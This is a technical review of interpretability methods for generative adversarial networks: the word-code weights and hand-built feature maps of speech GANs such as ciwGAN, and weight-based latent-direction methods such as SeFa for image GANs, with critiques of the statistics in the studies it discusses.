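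Both problems are easy to fix. Adding the bias to each word matrix before feeding it to the convolutional layers gives 3 and 1 for both generators. To measure size, one can subtract the average of the word matrices from each of them, which gives 1 and −1 for both. Šegedin and Beguš's experiment succeeded, which suggests that the word matrices in their generator hold enough information without the bias, but this may not be true of other generators.

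The bias matters even more in the original ciwGAN, because Beguš's published code, *fiwGAN ciwGAN* (2020), applies a ReLU directly after the first layer. Leaving out the bias would change which values the ReLU sets to zero, so someone repeating the experiment on that version should apply the ReLU to b + W_k before going further.

### What the silent noise variables show

The result for the noise variables is less informative than it looks. By the same formula, feeding in a noise variable's matrix is like setting that variable to 1 and every other latent variable to 0, and leaving out the bias. This leaves no word code active, which never happens in training. Since the generator was trained to produce words based on the code, there is no reason to expect it to produce a word when no code is active.

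The result shows that these nine matrices contain no complete word, but the noise variables could still control the speaker's voice, the length of the word or a single sound. One could test this by adding a noise matrix to b + W_k and comparing the sound with and without it. It would make sense to subtract the matrix as well, since noise variables are negative as often as they are positive. But this is just latent traversal with the other noise variables held at zero.

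### How far the result generalises

The experiment used one trained generator, and similar generators can turn out quite differently. In Beguš's ciwGAN with five words, one code produced "rag" in 98 of 100 outputs. In his ciwGAN with ten words, no code clearly stood for "rag", and the best code for "rag" produced "dark" far more often.

Schenck and Beguš (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, found a similar problem with tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in Mandarin. They trained three ciwGANs, each with four codes for the four tones, and then measured the pitch of 9,840 outputs from each generator. The table shows how much of the variation in pitch a statistical model could explain from the code or, for the real recordings, from the tone:

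| | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 26.7% |
| Generator trained on men's voices | 12% |
| Generator trained on women's voices | 1.8% |
| Generator trained on both | 2.1% |

Only the generator trained on men's voices consistently encoded all four tones. One successful ciwGAN therefore does not guarantee that the next will organise its codes in the same way, although the table does not show how much would change if the training were repeated on the same data, because these generators had different training data. The differences between codes were statistically significant in all three generators (p < 0.001), including the two that had mostly failed. For weight sizes too, training several generators would be more informative than a significance test on one, particularly because rescaling the weights of neighbouring layers can change their sizes without affecting the sound.

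### What the method saves

The main practical advantage of reading the weights is having much less to label. To test his five-word ciwGAN, Beguš generated 100 outputs per code at each of two points in training, and a trained phonetician who didn't know the details of the experiment transcribed all 1,000. Measuring weight size requires no outputs. Feeding in the weight matrices produces one sound per variable, so nine sounds cover all the word codes and 100 would cover the whole latent vector. A researcher still has to run the later layers and identify the sounds, ideally with a listener who doesn't know which word to expect.

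Most of this saving comes from leaving out the noise. Nine latent vectors, each with one word code set to 1 and all the noise set to 0, would also produce only nine sounds to label.

A single sound per code also doesn't show how reliably the code works. In Beguš's five-word generator, the code he assigned to "oily" produced "oily" in 26 outputs out of 100 and "water" in 61. Its weight matrix would produce one sound, perhaps a clear "oily" or a clear "water", and neither would show that the code produces both words. Measuring reliability still requires generating many outputs with random noise.

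Researchers can take a weight matrix apart. For example, they can cut the weight column for a vowel out of a word's matrix and feed it to the convolutional layers on its own. They can't do this by changing the latent vector, because no setting of it switches on a word code for a single time step.

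## Testing parts of the weights with hand-built feature maps

The convolutional layers can process any feature map of the right shape, including maps that the first layer never produces. A researcher can therefore build a feature map by hand, run it through these layers and see what image or sound comes out. In their second experiment, Šegedin and Beguš built such maps from pieces of the weight matrices that belong to ciwGAN's nine word codes.

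Šegedin and Beguš wanted to know how the generator stores words that share a sound, such as "greasy" and "carry", which both end in /i/, the vowel in "see". The first layer might store each word as a whole, with unrelated weights for the /i/ in each. Or it might use similar weights for similar sounds in different words. Training does not directly reward similar weights, and they point out that it may even discourage them, because the Q-network can distinguish words more easily when they have less in common.

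### Cutting vowels out of words

Each word matrix has 16 weight columns, one per time step, and each column holds 1,024 weights, one per channel. Šegedin and Beguš fed single columns to the convolutional layers and looked for those whose output contained only a vowel. They found 12, with two each in "greasy", "carry" and "water", and one in each of the six words with a single vowel.

Šegedin and Beguš chose the columns because they produced lone vowels, so the informative result is that every vowel had such a column. This would be more convincing if a listener identified the vowels without knowing which word each column came from, because one time step corresponds to only 64 milliseconds of sound and vowels that short are easy to confuse.

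### Comparing vowels across words

Next, Šegedin and Beguš calculated the correlation for all 66 pairs of the 12 columns. A correlation near 1 means that two columns have their high and low weights in the same channels. They also averaged each output over time to get its spectrum, the strength of the sound at 1,000 frequencies, and correlated the spectra to compare the sounds.

Speakers produce high vowels, such as those in "suit" and "greasy", with the tongue close to the roof of the mouth. The columns for these vowels tended to correlate positively with each other, even across different words, but not with the columns for lower vowels. For example, the column for the first /i/ in "greasy" correlated positively with the column for the vowel in the word the paper calls "beer", and negatively with the columns for /a/ in "wash", "dark" and "water".

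The spectra showed a similar pattern. All their correlations were positive, so only the differences between pairs are informative. (The paper's description of the spectra gives high front vowels a high first resonance and a low second one, which is the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect the correlations.)

The /i/ at the end of "carry" was an exception, because its column did not group with those of the other high vowels. The vowel's spectrum was also closer to those of the low vowels than the other high vowels' spectra were. This fits the idea that similar weights produce similar sounds, but it counts against the stronger claim that the generator has one fixed pattern of weights for each English vowel.

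The architecture partly explains this result. The convolutional filters are the same at every time step, so a column that produces /i/ early in one word will produce nearly the same /i/ later in another. This makes reusing the column easy for the generator to learn, but it isn't the only solution, because a column has 1,024 weights and many different columns could probably produce almost the same vowel. The correlations show that training produced related columns for related vowels, at least in this generator.

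Šegedin and Beguš compare the two sets of correlations by eye. A permutation test would be more rigorous: shuffle the vowel labels in one set thousands of times and count how often the shuffled set matches the other as well as the real one does. Treating the 66 pairs as independent observations would be a mistake, because each column appears in 11 of them.

The correlations also depend on the partly arbitrary division between the bias and the word matrices. Here is a made-up example with four channels and two vowels at the same time step, in which the bias makes up for whatever is added to the columns:

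| | Column from word 1 | Column from word 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1 |
| After adding 3, 3, −3, −3 to both | 4, 2, −2, −4 | 2, 4, −4, −2 | 0.8 |

After the shared addition, two columns that looked like opposites look alike, although the generator's output for both words is unchanged. This makes the sign of any single correlation hard to interpret. Subtracting the average word matrix first, as for the sizes of the weights, would solve the problem. The shared addition probably does not explain why high and low vowels separate, because it tends to push all the correlations at one time step in the same direction.

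### Three columns in a row

If weight columns work like letters, rearranging them should give a predictable result. Šegedin and Beguš first fed the convolutional layers three copies of the column for the second vowel of "greasy". The resulting sound began with an /s/, which the single column had not produced. The same happened with three copies of the vowel column from "suit".

They then mixed the two columns. Two choices for each of three positions give eight possible sequences, including the two they had already tried. All eight produced an /s/ followed by a vowel, which resembled "see" or "sue". The outputs differed only in how much hiss and vowel they contained.

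Šegedin and Beguš conclude that the columns can serve as interchangeable building blocks, because columns from different words affect each other in the same way as copies of a single column. They also note that the same column gives a plain vowel when alone and an /s/ plus a vowel when it has neighbours, so a column does not correspond to exactly one speech sound.

The experiment lacks an important control. Both vowels come directly after an /s/ in their own words, so the /s/ in the output could come from these particular columns or from the arrangement. Testing three copies of a vowel column from "water" or "carry" would distinguish these explanations. If they also produced an /s/, the cause would be something about short, repetitive feature maps. If they produced only a vowel, or perhaps a trace of the consonant before it, the columns must contain information about the neighbouring sounds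 in their words.

The layer sizes suggest a simple reason why the /s/ appears only when a column has neighbours. With WaveGAN's filters, one column affects 25 steps after the first upsampling layer, and its reach then grows with each layer:

25 → 121 → 505 → 2,041 → 8,185

The last number is in samples, so a single column can influence up to half a second of sound, though its effect is probably strongest near the middle. But each layer keeps only four output steps per input step and cuts off anything past the edges. A feature map with one column therefore gives 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds, while three columns give 192 milliseconds. The longer output can include what the second and third columns contribute before their own time steps, which is where the /s/ belongs in "suit" and "greasy".

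On this account, each column contributes to the /s/, but the single-column test cuts that part off. One could check this by placing a single column in the middle of a full feature map of 16 time steps, with zeros elsewhere. If the output has hiss before the vowel, the column doesn't need neighbours to produce it.

Some sounds can also come from the architecture rather than from training. Donahue and colleagues fed single impulses to the first convolutional layer of 1,000 untrained WaveGAN generators with random weights. On average, the output had sharp peaks at 250 Hz, 1,000 Hz and 4,000 Hz, which match the rates at which the successive layers operate. Trained WaveGANs often have a faint pitched noise at related frequencies. A tone at 250 Hz is within the range of human voices, so a hand-built feature map could produce a sound that seems voiced for reasons unrelated to speech. Running the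 same columns through an untrained generator would show which parts of the output come from the architecture alone.

### Dividing a column into groups of channels

Šegedin and Beguš considered two explanations for the /s/. Some channels of the column might encode the /s/ and others the vowel, or the filters might combine the vowel's activations into an /s/ whenever they occur several times in a row. To test these explanations, they divided the 1,024 channels into 16 groups of 64. For each group, they fed the convolutional layers three copies of the column with all other channels set to zero. If the filters create the /s/ from the vowel's activations, every group should produce about the same mixture of hiss and vowel.

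The groups gave different sounds:

| Channels kept | Output |
|---|---|
| 257 to 320 | Vowel only |
| 577 to 640 | Much the same as the whole column |
| 641 to 704 | Hiss only |

This supports the idea that different channels encode the hiss and the vowel. It also partly makes up for the missing control. Channels 257 to 320 were repeated three times like the others and still gave no /s/, so the three-column arrangement does not put an /s/ in front of every input.

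The groups also show that much of the information in the column is redundant, because 64 channels alone (6% of the total) can produce a sound like that of the whole column. Šegedin and Beguš suggest that a generator with far fewer channels might therefore learn equally well.

The evidence for separate hiss channels is weaker than the table suggests. The channels have no meaningful order in this network, so each group is arbitrary. A different division might spread the hiss over several groups or combine it with the vowel. Testing many random groups of 64 channels would show how often the two sounds separate.

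Setting 960 channels to zero is also a much larger intervention than the ablations in GAN Dissection, which usually switch off 20 of 512 units. Each filter adds up the contributions of all the channels, so with a sixteenth of the channels left, the sum shrinks to about a sixteenth if the contributions all have the same sign, or about a quarter if their signs are random. The later ReLUs may then set different values to zero than they would for the whole column. The layers might also produce hiss from any input they can't turn into a clear sound. Feeding random values of the same size into the same 64 channels would test this. If that also produces hiss, channels 641 to 704 may have no special connection with /s/.

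### Feature maps outside the reach of the latent vector

Research on images reached the same point from a different direction. To edit a photograph with a GAN, one first has to find an input that makes the generator reproduce it, and often no latent vector does this well. Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019), in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images*, searched for a suitable feature map instead. They used BigGAN and worked in two steps. First they looked for the latent vector z whose image came closest to the photograph. Then they kept z fixed and added a correction δ to the output of the first layer:

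image = later layers(first layer(z) + δ)

The search for δ minimises the difference between the generated image and the photograph, plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in δ. The penalty keeps most of the corrections at zero. The reconstructions were much closer to the photographs than those from z alone. Interpolating around these feature maps also gave new, plausible images, which no latent vector could have produced.

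The penalty was essential. When Pividori and colleagues left it out, they could still find feature maps that reproduced the photographs, but these maps were so unlike anything the first layer produces that moving them in any direction made the image worse. A good output therefore doesn't prove that the feature map is meaningful. Šegedin and Beguš's three-column maps had no such safeguard, although each column came from trained weights.

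Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a similar search in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* to find objects that a generator leaves out. Every image the generator produces passes through its later layers, so if no feature map makes those layers produce a particular fence, no latent vector will make the whole generator produce it either. For a Progressive GAN trained on churches, the closest reconstructions left out large human figures and the parallel bars of fences.

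Even if a feature map makes the later layers draw a fence, the generator may never draw one, because its first layers may never produce that map. Similarly, the eight column sequences show that ciwGAN's convolutional layers can produce an /s/ and a vowel from mixed columns, but not that the generator combines columns this way when it generates a word.

Even if no latent vector can reach a given feature map, one may still reach the sound that the map produces. Beguš trained a fiwGAN on eight words, none of which contains the sequence [st]. He set all three of its word features to 2, the pattern that usually gave "dark". Of the 100 outputs, 35 contained an [s], and some of these were clearly "start" or "sart". Ordinary latent manipulation, only slightly outside the training range, had produced a word that was not in the training data.

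This [s] may have come from the training recordings. In TIMIT, the word "suit" often follows "dark", and in about 27 of the 100 recordings of "dark" that Beguš examined, the [k] ended in a hiss like an [s]. The generator had therefore learned to associate "dark" with this noise, but at the end of the word. Since there are other ways to get new words, hand-built feature maps are useful mainly because they let a researcher decide exactly which piece goes where.

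### Random feature maps and a narrower first layer

Šegedin and Beguš's columns still come from the first layer. In a follow-up study in June 2025, Ferenc Šegedin replaced that layer's output with random numbers to test whether the convolutional layers themselves have learned a phonotactic restriction, a rule about which sounds can occur together. If they have, the restriction should affect the sound even when the feature map is unrelated to any word.

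The generators learned from sets of six synthetic words, and the restriction depended on the set. Some generators had the usual 1,024 channels after the first layer, and others had only 8. Šegedin generated 200 outputs per condition, some in the normal way and some from random feature maps.

The outputs from random feature maps resembled speech only with 8 channels. Šegedin found that these outputs and those that had passed through the first layer were "equally biased" by the restriction. He concludes that the convolutional layers can apply the sound pattern to inputs other than the word-specific ones that the first layer learned to produce.

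The number of channels changes what a random feature map is, however. The table compares the two versions, assuming that both have 100 latent variables and that all layers after the first upsampling layer are the same as in WaveGAN:

| | 1,024 channels | 8 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the feature map | 16,384 | 128 |
| Dimensions that the latent vector can reach | 100 | 100 |
| Average share of a random map within those dimensions | 0.6% | 78% |
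| Weights in the first layer | 1,638,400 | 12,800 |
| Weights in the first upsampling layer | 13,107,200 | 102,400 |

(The share is of the map's squared length, measured from the bias.) With 1,024 channels, a random map is almost entirely outside the slice that the first layer can reach, so it is not surprising that the convolutional layers turn it into noise. With 8 channels, most of the map is inside that slice, so it is close to what the first layer would produce for an unusual latent vector, perhaps one with several word codes partly active at once.

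This gives a less interesting explanation for the success of the 8-channel version. The random maps may produce speech because they lie mostly within the space that the first layer can reach. If so, the experiment bypasses that layer's weights but doesn't test the convolutions on very different inputs. One could check this by removing the reachable part of each random map, scaling what remains in the other 28 dimensions up to the map's usual size, and feeding in the result. If the output is still speech and still shows the restriction, Šegedin's conclusion becomes much stronger.

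The narrow generator is also a different network, trained with 8 channels from the start. Its first upsampling layer has fewer than 1% of the usual weights, and its first layer can pass on far less detail about each moment. The convolutional layers may therefore have learned to do some of what the first layer does in a standard generator. The result would then be true of 8-channel generators but be weak evidence about the ciwGAN whose vowel columns Šegedin and Beguš examined.

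### What the regression supports

Šegedin compared the two kinds of input by measuring a duration in the outputs and fitting a regression. The training condition changed this duration by 0.021 seconds. The interaction, the difference in this effect between random feature maps and the first layer's output, was −0.0076 seconds (standard error 0.006, p = 0.177).

A p-value of 0.177 means that the data do not clearly show a difference. It does not mean that the two effects are equal. The 95% confidence interval is more helpful here:

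−0.0076 ± 1.96 × 0.006 = about −0.019 to 0.004 seconds

A difference of −0.019 seconds would be almost as large as the training effect. The data are therefore compatible with an equal effect for both kinds of input, but also with almost no effect for one of them.

To show that the effects are equal for practical purposes, Šegedin would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 5 milliseconds, the standard error would have to fall to about 2.5 milliseconds, even if the estimated difference were zero. That would take more than five times as many outputs.

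A weaker conclusion holds up better. In the usual way of setting up such a regression, 0.021 seconds is the effect for one kind of input, and adding the interaction gives the effect for the other:

0.021 − 0.0076 = 0.0134 seconds

The study reports t = 5.12. If this is the t-value for the training effect, the standard error of that effect is 0.021 / 5.12, or about 0.004. If the outputs are independent, the standard error for the other kind of input must also be about 0.004, because the squares of the two standard errors must add up to the square of 0.006. The smaller effect is then about three standard errors above zero. So the random feature maps probably show some effect of training, whichever of the two numbers belongs to them. The claim that the effect is equally strong for both kinds of input needs more evidence.

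The p-value printed next to t = 5.12 is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which cannot be right. In a large sample, this t gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and a p-value below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ would require a t of about 8.2. The effect is highly significant either way, but the mismatch is a reason to recompute the regression from the original data.

Šegedin also annotated all the outputs himself. He had to decide where each sound began and ended, and an effect of 21 milliseconds is small enough for slightly different decisions to matter, especially if he knew which generator an output came from. Beguš reduced this risk for his five-word ciwGAN by using an outside transcriber. Having a second person measure even a quarter of the outputs, without knowing their origin, would show how large this problem is.

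### What the convolutional layers could have memorised

If a larger study finds the same effect for random maps and for the first layer's output, the convolutional layers must carry the sound pattern, because random numbers contain no information about it. These layers may have learned a general relation between neighbouring sounds, or they may have stored fragments of the training words that random inputs trigger.

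Stored fragments are a serious possibility because a single column affects half a second of output, which is longer than many spoken words. The filters could in principle produce a whole syllable, consonant and vowel together, from the values at one time step. Every such fragment would obey the restriction, because every training word does. Skipping the first layer removes the weights that belong to particular words, but it doesn't remove any information about words stored in the later layers.

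If the random maps produce syllables that occur in none of the six training words, and these syllables also follow the restriction, copying cannot explain why. There should be many such syllables to look for, since there are only six training words. The eight column sequences from "suit" and "greasy" cannot rule out copying, because /s/ followed by /i/ or /u/ occurs in the training words.

One could also freeze the convolutional layers of a trained generator and train a new first layer for words that break the restriction. If the new layer learns these words as quickly as words that follow the restriction, the restriction was mostly in the old first layer. If it learns them slowly or not at all, the convolutional layers are probably the obstacle. This test would also work with 1,024 channels, so it would not require the narrow version of the network.

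### Narrow layers in discriminators

Šegedin later studied the effect of narrow layers in the discriminator by training WaveGANs with 2, 8, 32 or 1,024 channels in the discriminator's last feature map. The Annual Meeting on Phonology (2026) published the study, *Evaluating Wasserstein GAN Discriminators as Models of Well-Formedness Judgments*, in March.

The training data were synthetic words with two vowels, each either /i/ or /a/, spoken by four Spanish voices. In one condition, the two vowels of a word were always the same, and in the other they were always different. Each condition had 2,000 recordings. A discriminator that has learned the pattern should give higher scores to new words that follow it. The table shows how much higher the scores were for words with two identical vowels:

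| Channels | Trained on identical vowels | Trained on different vowels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 (p = 0.117) | −0.44 (p = 0.319) |
| 8 | 1.74 (p = 0.023) | −2.09 (p = 0.015) |
| 32 | 2.36 (p = 0.014) | −2.85 (p = 0.001) |
| 1,024 | 3.04 (p < 0.00001) | −3.77 (p = 0.018) |

The effect has the expected sign in every row, but it shrinks as the layer gets narrower and is not significant with 2 channels. Even the best discriminators could not reliably classify single words, because the scores of the two kinds of word overlapped substantially. Šegedin had hoped that a narrow layer would force single features to represent the pattern, but he found no feature in any of the discriminators that cleanly separated identical from different vowels.

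These results do not carry over directly to generators, because a discriminator turns sound into a score. Each cell in the table also comes from a single trained network. Still, in these discriminators a narrow layer made the sound pattern weaker without making it easier to find, which suggests that narrowing a layer is not always a harmless way to make a network easier to study. The study did not test random feature maps, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the result from the 8-channel generators.

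## Finding directions by factorising the first weights

Šegedin and Beguš examined the weights of one latent variable at a time, which suits a speech generator whose word codes already have meanings. For image generators, Shen and Zhou's method, SeFa (short for semantic factorisation), uses the first layer's weights to compute directions that mix many latent variables. It needs no labels, generated images or training, and takes less than a second per generator.

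### The direction that changes the first layer most

The first layer computes y = Az + b. Moving the latent vector by α along a direction n gives

A(z + αn) + b = y + α·An

The change, α·An, does not depend on z. The same step therefore changes the first layer's output in exactly the same way from every starting point. If An is zero, the step has no effect on the layer at all. Shen and Zhou look for the opposite case:

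n₁ = the vector n of length 1 with the largest ‖An‖²

Without the limit on length, one could increase ‖An‖² for ever by making n longer. To solve the problem, they add the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative to zero, which gives

AᵀA·n = λ·n

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA, a vector that this matrix only scales, and λ equals ‖An‖². The square root of λ is the direction's gain, the size of the change in y per unit of movement along n. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the best direction, the one with the second largest λ is the best direction at right angles to it, and so on.

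A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what this adds to measuring the size of weights:

```
A = | 2  1 |        AᵀA = | 5  4 |
    | 1  2 |              | 4  5 |
```

| Direction n | An | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| First variable only, (1, 0) | (2, 1) | √5 = 2.24 |
| Second variable only, (0, 1) | (1, 2) | √5 = 2.24 |
| Both together, (1, 1)/√2 | (2.12, 2.12) | 3 |
| One up, one down, (1, −1)/√2 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 |

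The two variables have weights of equal size, so moving either alone has an equally large effect. But moving both up has three times the effect of moving them in opposite directions, because their weights largely overlap. The 5s in AᵀA are the squared sizes of each variable's weights, and the 4s measure the overlap, which a ranking by weight size ignores.

### Which weights go into A

In Progressive GAN, A is the first layer's weight matrix, and AᵀA is only 512 by 512. StyleGAN has no such layer. There, Shen and Zhou use the affine maps that turn w into styles, and the directions they find are directions in w. They choose a set of layers and stack the matrices of these layers on top of each other. The squared gain of a direction is then the sum of its squared gains in the separate layers:

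‖An‖² = ‖A₁n‖² + ‖A₂n‖² + ‖A₃n‖² + …

The kind of direction found depends on which layers are factorised. In a StyleGAN trained on cars, directions from the first layers turned the car, those from the middle layers changed its shape, and those from the last layers changed its colour. BigGAN's latent vector enters both the first layer and later blocks, so the method needs the weights from both places. Shen and Zhou leave out BigGAN's class embedding.

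A layer with large weights dominates the sum, so the directions depend on how the weights are scaled. Zhang and Schomaker (2022) point out in *OptGAN* that people usually normalise A before running SeFa. Dividing the whole matrix by one number doesn't affect the directions or their order, but scaling each row to length 1 can change both. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has gains of 3 and 1 for its two variables. After each row is scaled, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every direction has a gain of 1. Anyone who reports SeFa directions should therefore say how they scaled the weights.

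These experiments all used images. Applying SeFa to ciwGAN would take more care, because exactly one word code is 1 at any time. If the two variables in the worked example were word codes, the only possible change in training would be from one word to the other, along (1, −1). SeFa would still rank (1, 1) first, although it raises both codes at once. Subtracting the average word matrix before applying SeFa, as for weight sizes, solves this by reducing the gain of (1, 1) to 0 while the gain of (1, −1) stays at 1.

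### When SeFa equals principal component analysis

GANSpace runs PCA on sampled values, while SeFa uses only weights. For a single linear layer they should agree. If the latent variables are independent and each has variance σ², the covariance matrix of the layer's output is

σ²·AAᵀ

Its eigenvectors are the vectors An₁, An₂ and so on, scaled to length 1. The output's standard deviation along each one is σ times the corresponding gain. In the worked example, the outputs would spread three times as far along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). PCA on many sampled outputs would find the same two patterns, apart from sampling error.

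On BigGAN, GANSpace runs PCA on the output of the first linear layer. With unlimited samples, its regression step gives each SeFa direction divided by that direction's gain, so the two methods differ only in step length.

Zhang and Schomaker tested the agreement on DiverGAN, a text-to-image generator. They ran GANSpace on 10,000 sampled outputs of DiverGAN's first layer. The first four directions from GANSpace, SeFa and ordinary PCA were almost identical on pictures of both birds and everyday scenes. Some pointed the opposite way, which doesn't matter because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary.

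Their explanation is that SeFa is nearly the same as PCA on the weights themselves, with each row of A as a data point. Unlike SeFa, PCA first subtracts each column's mean, which can matter a great deal in a small matrix. In the worked example, subtracting the column means of 1.5 reduces the gain of SeFa's top direction, (1, 1), to 0. The effect should be small in a layer with thousands of outputs if each variable's weights average close to zero.

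On StyleGAN the two methods measure different things. GANSpace runs PCA on w, so its result depends on how w is distributed and not on the style weights. SeFa uses the style weights and ignores the distribution of w. A made-up example with two numbers in w shows how they can disagree:

| | Standard deviation in w | Gain of the style weights | Standard deviation in the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 1 | 5 |
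| Second number | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GANSpace would rank the first number higher (5 against 1), while SeFa would rank the second higher (3 against 1). PCA on the styles would take both into account. Equal steps in w are also not equally extreme, since a step of 3 is well within the normal range of the first number but is three standard deviations for the second.

### SeFa compared with directions from labels

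Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on 2,000 faces from a Progressive GAN, using the same kind of rescoring test as the InterFaceGAN paper.

| Direction | InterFaceGAN: intended change | Largest side effect | SeFa: intended change | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | −0.09 (age) | 0.51 | −0.11 (gender) |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.20 (age) | 0.55 | 0.46 (age) |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.35 (gender) | 0.34 | −0.25 (gender) |
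| Glasses | 0.24 | 0.37 (gender) | 0.09 | 0.55 (gender) |
| Smile | 0.60 | −0.07 (gender) | 0.42 | −0.16 (glasses) |

SeFa uses no labels, yet it does almost as well as InterFaceGAN on pose. Its gender direction is almost as strong as InterFaceGAN's, but changes apparent age nearly as much as gender.

SeFa found no direction specific to glasses. All five scores in its glasses row are identical to those in its gender row, so the two rows evidently describe the same direction. The age direction raises the glasses score slightly more, by 0.10. The paper's text says that age and glasses share a direction, which doesn't match the table.

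Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large variation, so a direction that adds them does not maximise ‖An‖². This is plausible and easy to check, because multiplying A by InterFaceGAN's glasses direction would give its gain. An ordinary gain would call for a different explanation. The 512 eigenvectors together span the whole latent space, so every direction is a mixture of them, and the one for glasses may combine many eigenvectors that do not add glasses on their own. The failure is also specific to this generator, since SeFa found a direction that removes glasses in a StyleGAN trained on other photographs. Shen and Zhou used that direction to remove glasses from real portraits, after searching for the latent vectors that reproduced the portraits.

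The table covers only attributes for which a classifier exists, which favours InterFaceGAN. SeFa also found directions for hair colour, brightness and several hairstyles in the same Progressive GAN. InterFaceGAN is poorly suited to hairstyle because it divides faces into two groups.

### SeFa compared with GANSpace

On a StyleGAN trained on faces, Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with GANSpace:

| | Change in the attribute's score | Preferred by users | FID |
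|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.33 | 41% | 7.43 |
| SeFa | 0.38 | 59% | 7.36 |

Users looked at 2,000 edits and chose the method that changed the attribute better. The FIDs are almost equal because, as Shen and Zhou note, image quality depends mostly on the generator, which both methods share. The other two results favour SeFa, but they also depend on the direction chosen from each method to represent an attribute. Choosing a better GANSpace component, or applying it to fewer layers, might narrow the gap.

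A more recent comparison gives mixed results. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *U-Face*, present a rival method and test it against SeFa, GANSpace and others on three face generators. These are the average FIDs over five attributes:

| Generator | GANSpace | SeFa |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 50.94 | 56.32 |
| StyleGAN2 | 65.39 | 55.47 |
| Progressive GAN | 62.76 | 67.53 |

SeFa has the better FID only on StyleGAN2, but the table is weak evidence for either method. Its FIDs measure the distance between edited faces and the originals, so a method that barely changes the face gets a good score. Liu and colleagues also generated only 100 pairs of images per attribute, far too few for a reliable FID.

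They also measured how strongly the attributes are correlated in StyleGAN2 (lower is better). Averaged over the ten pairs of attributes, the correlation was 0.206 for SeFa, 0.218 for InterFaceGAN and 0.261 for GANSpace. SeFa again did worst on age and gender, at 0.533. U-Face averaged 0.096, but although Liu and colleagues call it unsupervised, it uses a boundary vector for each attribute, which is the kind of information that InterFaceGAN gets from labels. Without these vectors, its average rose to 0.274, worse than SeFa's.

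### Computing a shift or a zoom

SeFa returns whatever directions have the largest gain. Sometimes a researcher already knows what change to look for, such as moving the object to the right. Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without Optimization*, compute directions for such changes from the first layer's weights and bias.

Their method relies on the first feature map having the same layout as the image. In BigGAN this map is a 4 by 4 grid, so moving its contents by one cell should move the image by about a quarter of its width. They look for the latent step q that comes closest to doing this, by minimising

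mean over z of ‖D·(A(z + q) + b − P(Az + b))‖²

The matrix P moves the values to their new cells. D is a matrix of ones and zeros that ignores cells with nothing to receive, such as the left-hand column after a shift to the right. Since the latent variables average zero, the part that depends on z does not affect the best q, which is

q = (AᵀD²A)⁻¹·AᵀD²·(P − I)·b

The bias b is the layer's average output, and (P − I)·b is how that average would change if it moved. The formula picks the latent step that best imitates this change. In a made-up layer with one channel and three cells, let the bias be (1, 0, 0) and let the two latent variables have the weights (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). To shift everything one cell to the right, the formula gives q = (1, 0), and the layer's average output becomes

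(1, 0, 0) + (−1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0)

If the bias were zero, q would be zero too, and the method would find no direction. SeFa, by contrast, ignores the bias completely.

P enlarges the grid's contents to zoom in and keeps every second value to zoom out. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues measured the results with an object detector on images from 100 BigGAN categories. The shifts and zooms were similar to those of an earlier method that needs about 40 minutes of optimisation for each direction, but calculating them was about 10,000 times faster. The same formula could be tried on a WaveGAN, with P moving the feature map by one time step to delay a word by 64 milliseconds.

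### Paths that end

Moving along a straight line eventually takes the latent vector to improbable values and distorts the image. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues therefore also compute paths whose steps shrink:

next z = M·z + q

M multiplies each latent variable by its own constant, which they also compute from the weights. The constant is close to 1 if shifting or zooming hardly changes the variable's pattern of weights, and close to 0 if the new pattern is unrelated to the old one. With a constant of 0.5 and a q of 1, a variable that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and approaches 2. In general, as long as all the constants are smaller than 1 in size, the path ends at

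(I − M)⁻¹·q

so one can jump straight to the most strongly shifted or zoomed image.

This end point is the same for every starting point. That causes no problem in BigGAN, because most of the latent variables bypass the first layer and preserve the rest of the image. In Progressive GAN, the whole latent vector enters the first layer, so all paths for a given change would end at the same face.

Another solution is to move the latent vector along a circle towards the chosen direction, keeping its length constant. This keeps every point equally probable but also changes the vector along all the other directions. When Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues zoomed in on Labradors this way, the dogs also drifted towards the centre. BigGAN generates small dogs almost anywhere in the picture but large ones mostly in the middle.

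To prevent the drift, they used a smaller circle that varies only the zoom direction and the direction with the lowest gain. The average sideways shift fell to 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other paths. The zoom was slightly weaker, with dogs reaching an average area of 0.76 instead of 0.80 to 0.85.

### The same directions, judged differently

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues need a full set of directions to find the smaller circle. They compute these directions with a singular value decomposition of the first weights, which gives the same eigenvectors of AᵀA that SeFa uses. This took 327 milliseconds for a BigGAN that produces 512 by 512 pixel images, while GANSpace took 14 hours.

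They also report that GANSpace's directions were not at right angles and often repeated each other's effects. For one linear layer the two methods should agree, so the difference must come from something else, such as sampling error, the regression step or the choice of layer.

To support their directions, they measured how much the image changes after a step of length 3. The average LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, was 0.054 for their first 50 directions and 0.033 for GANSpace's. They consider the larger change better because it suggests more diverse effects. Liu and colleagues use the same measure but consider a smaller change better, because it suggests that the edit left the rest of the face alone. LPIPS does not distinguish intended changes from side effects, so it can't show on its own whether a larger change is better.

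Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also compared their directions with random ones. Each random direction changed several things at once, such as size, location and pose, while each of theirs had one main effect. They show this with example images, and only for directions that had the same effect in every category, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the computed directions have one main effect.

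### Independent components of the weights

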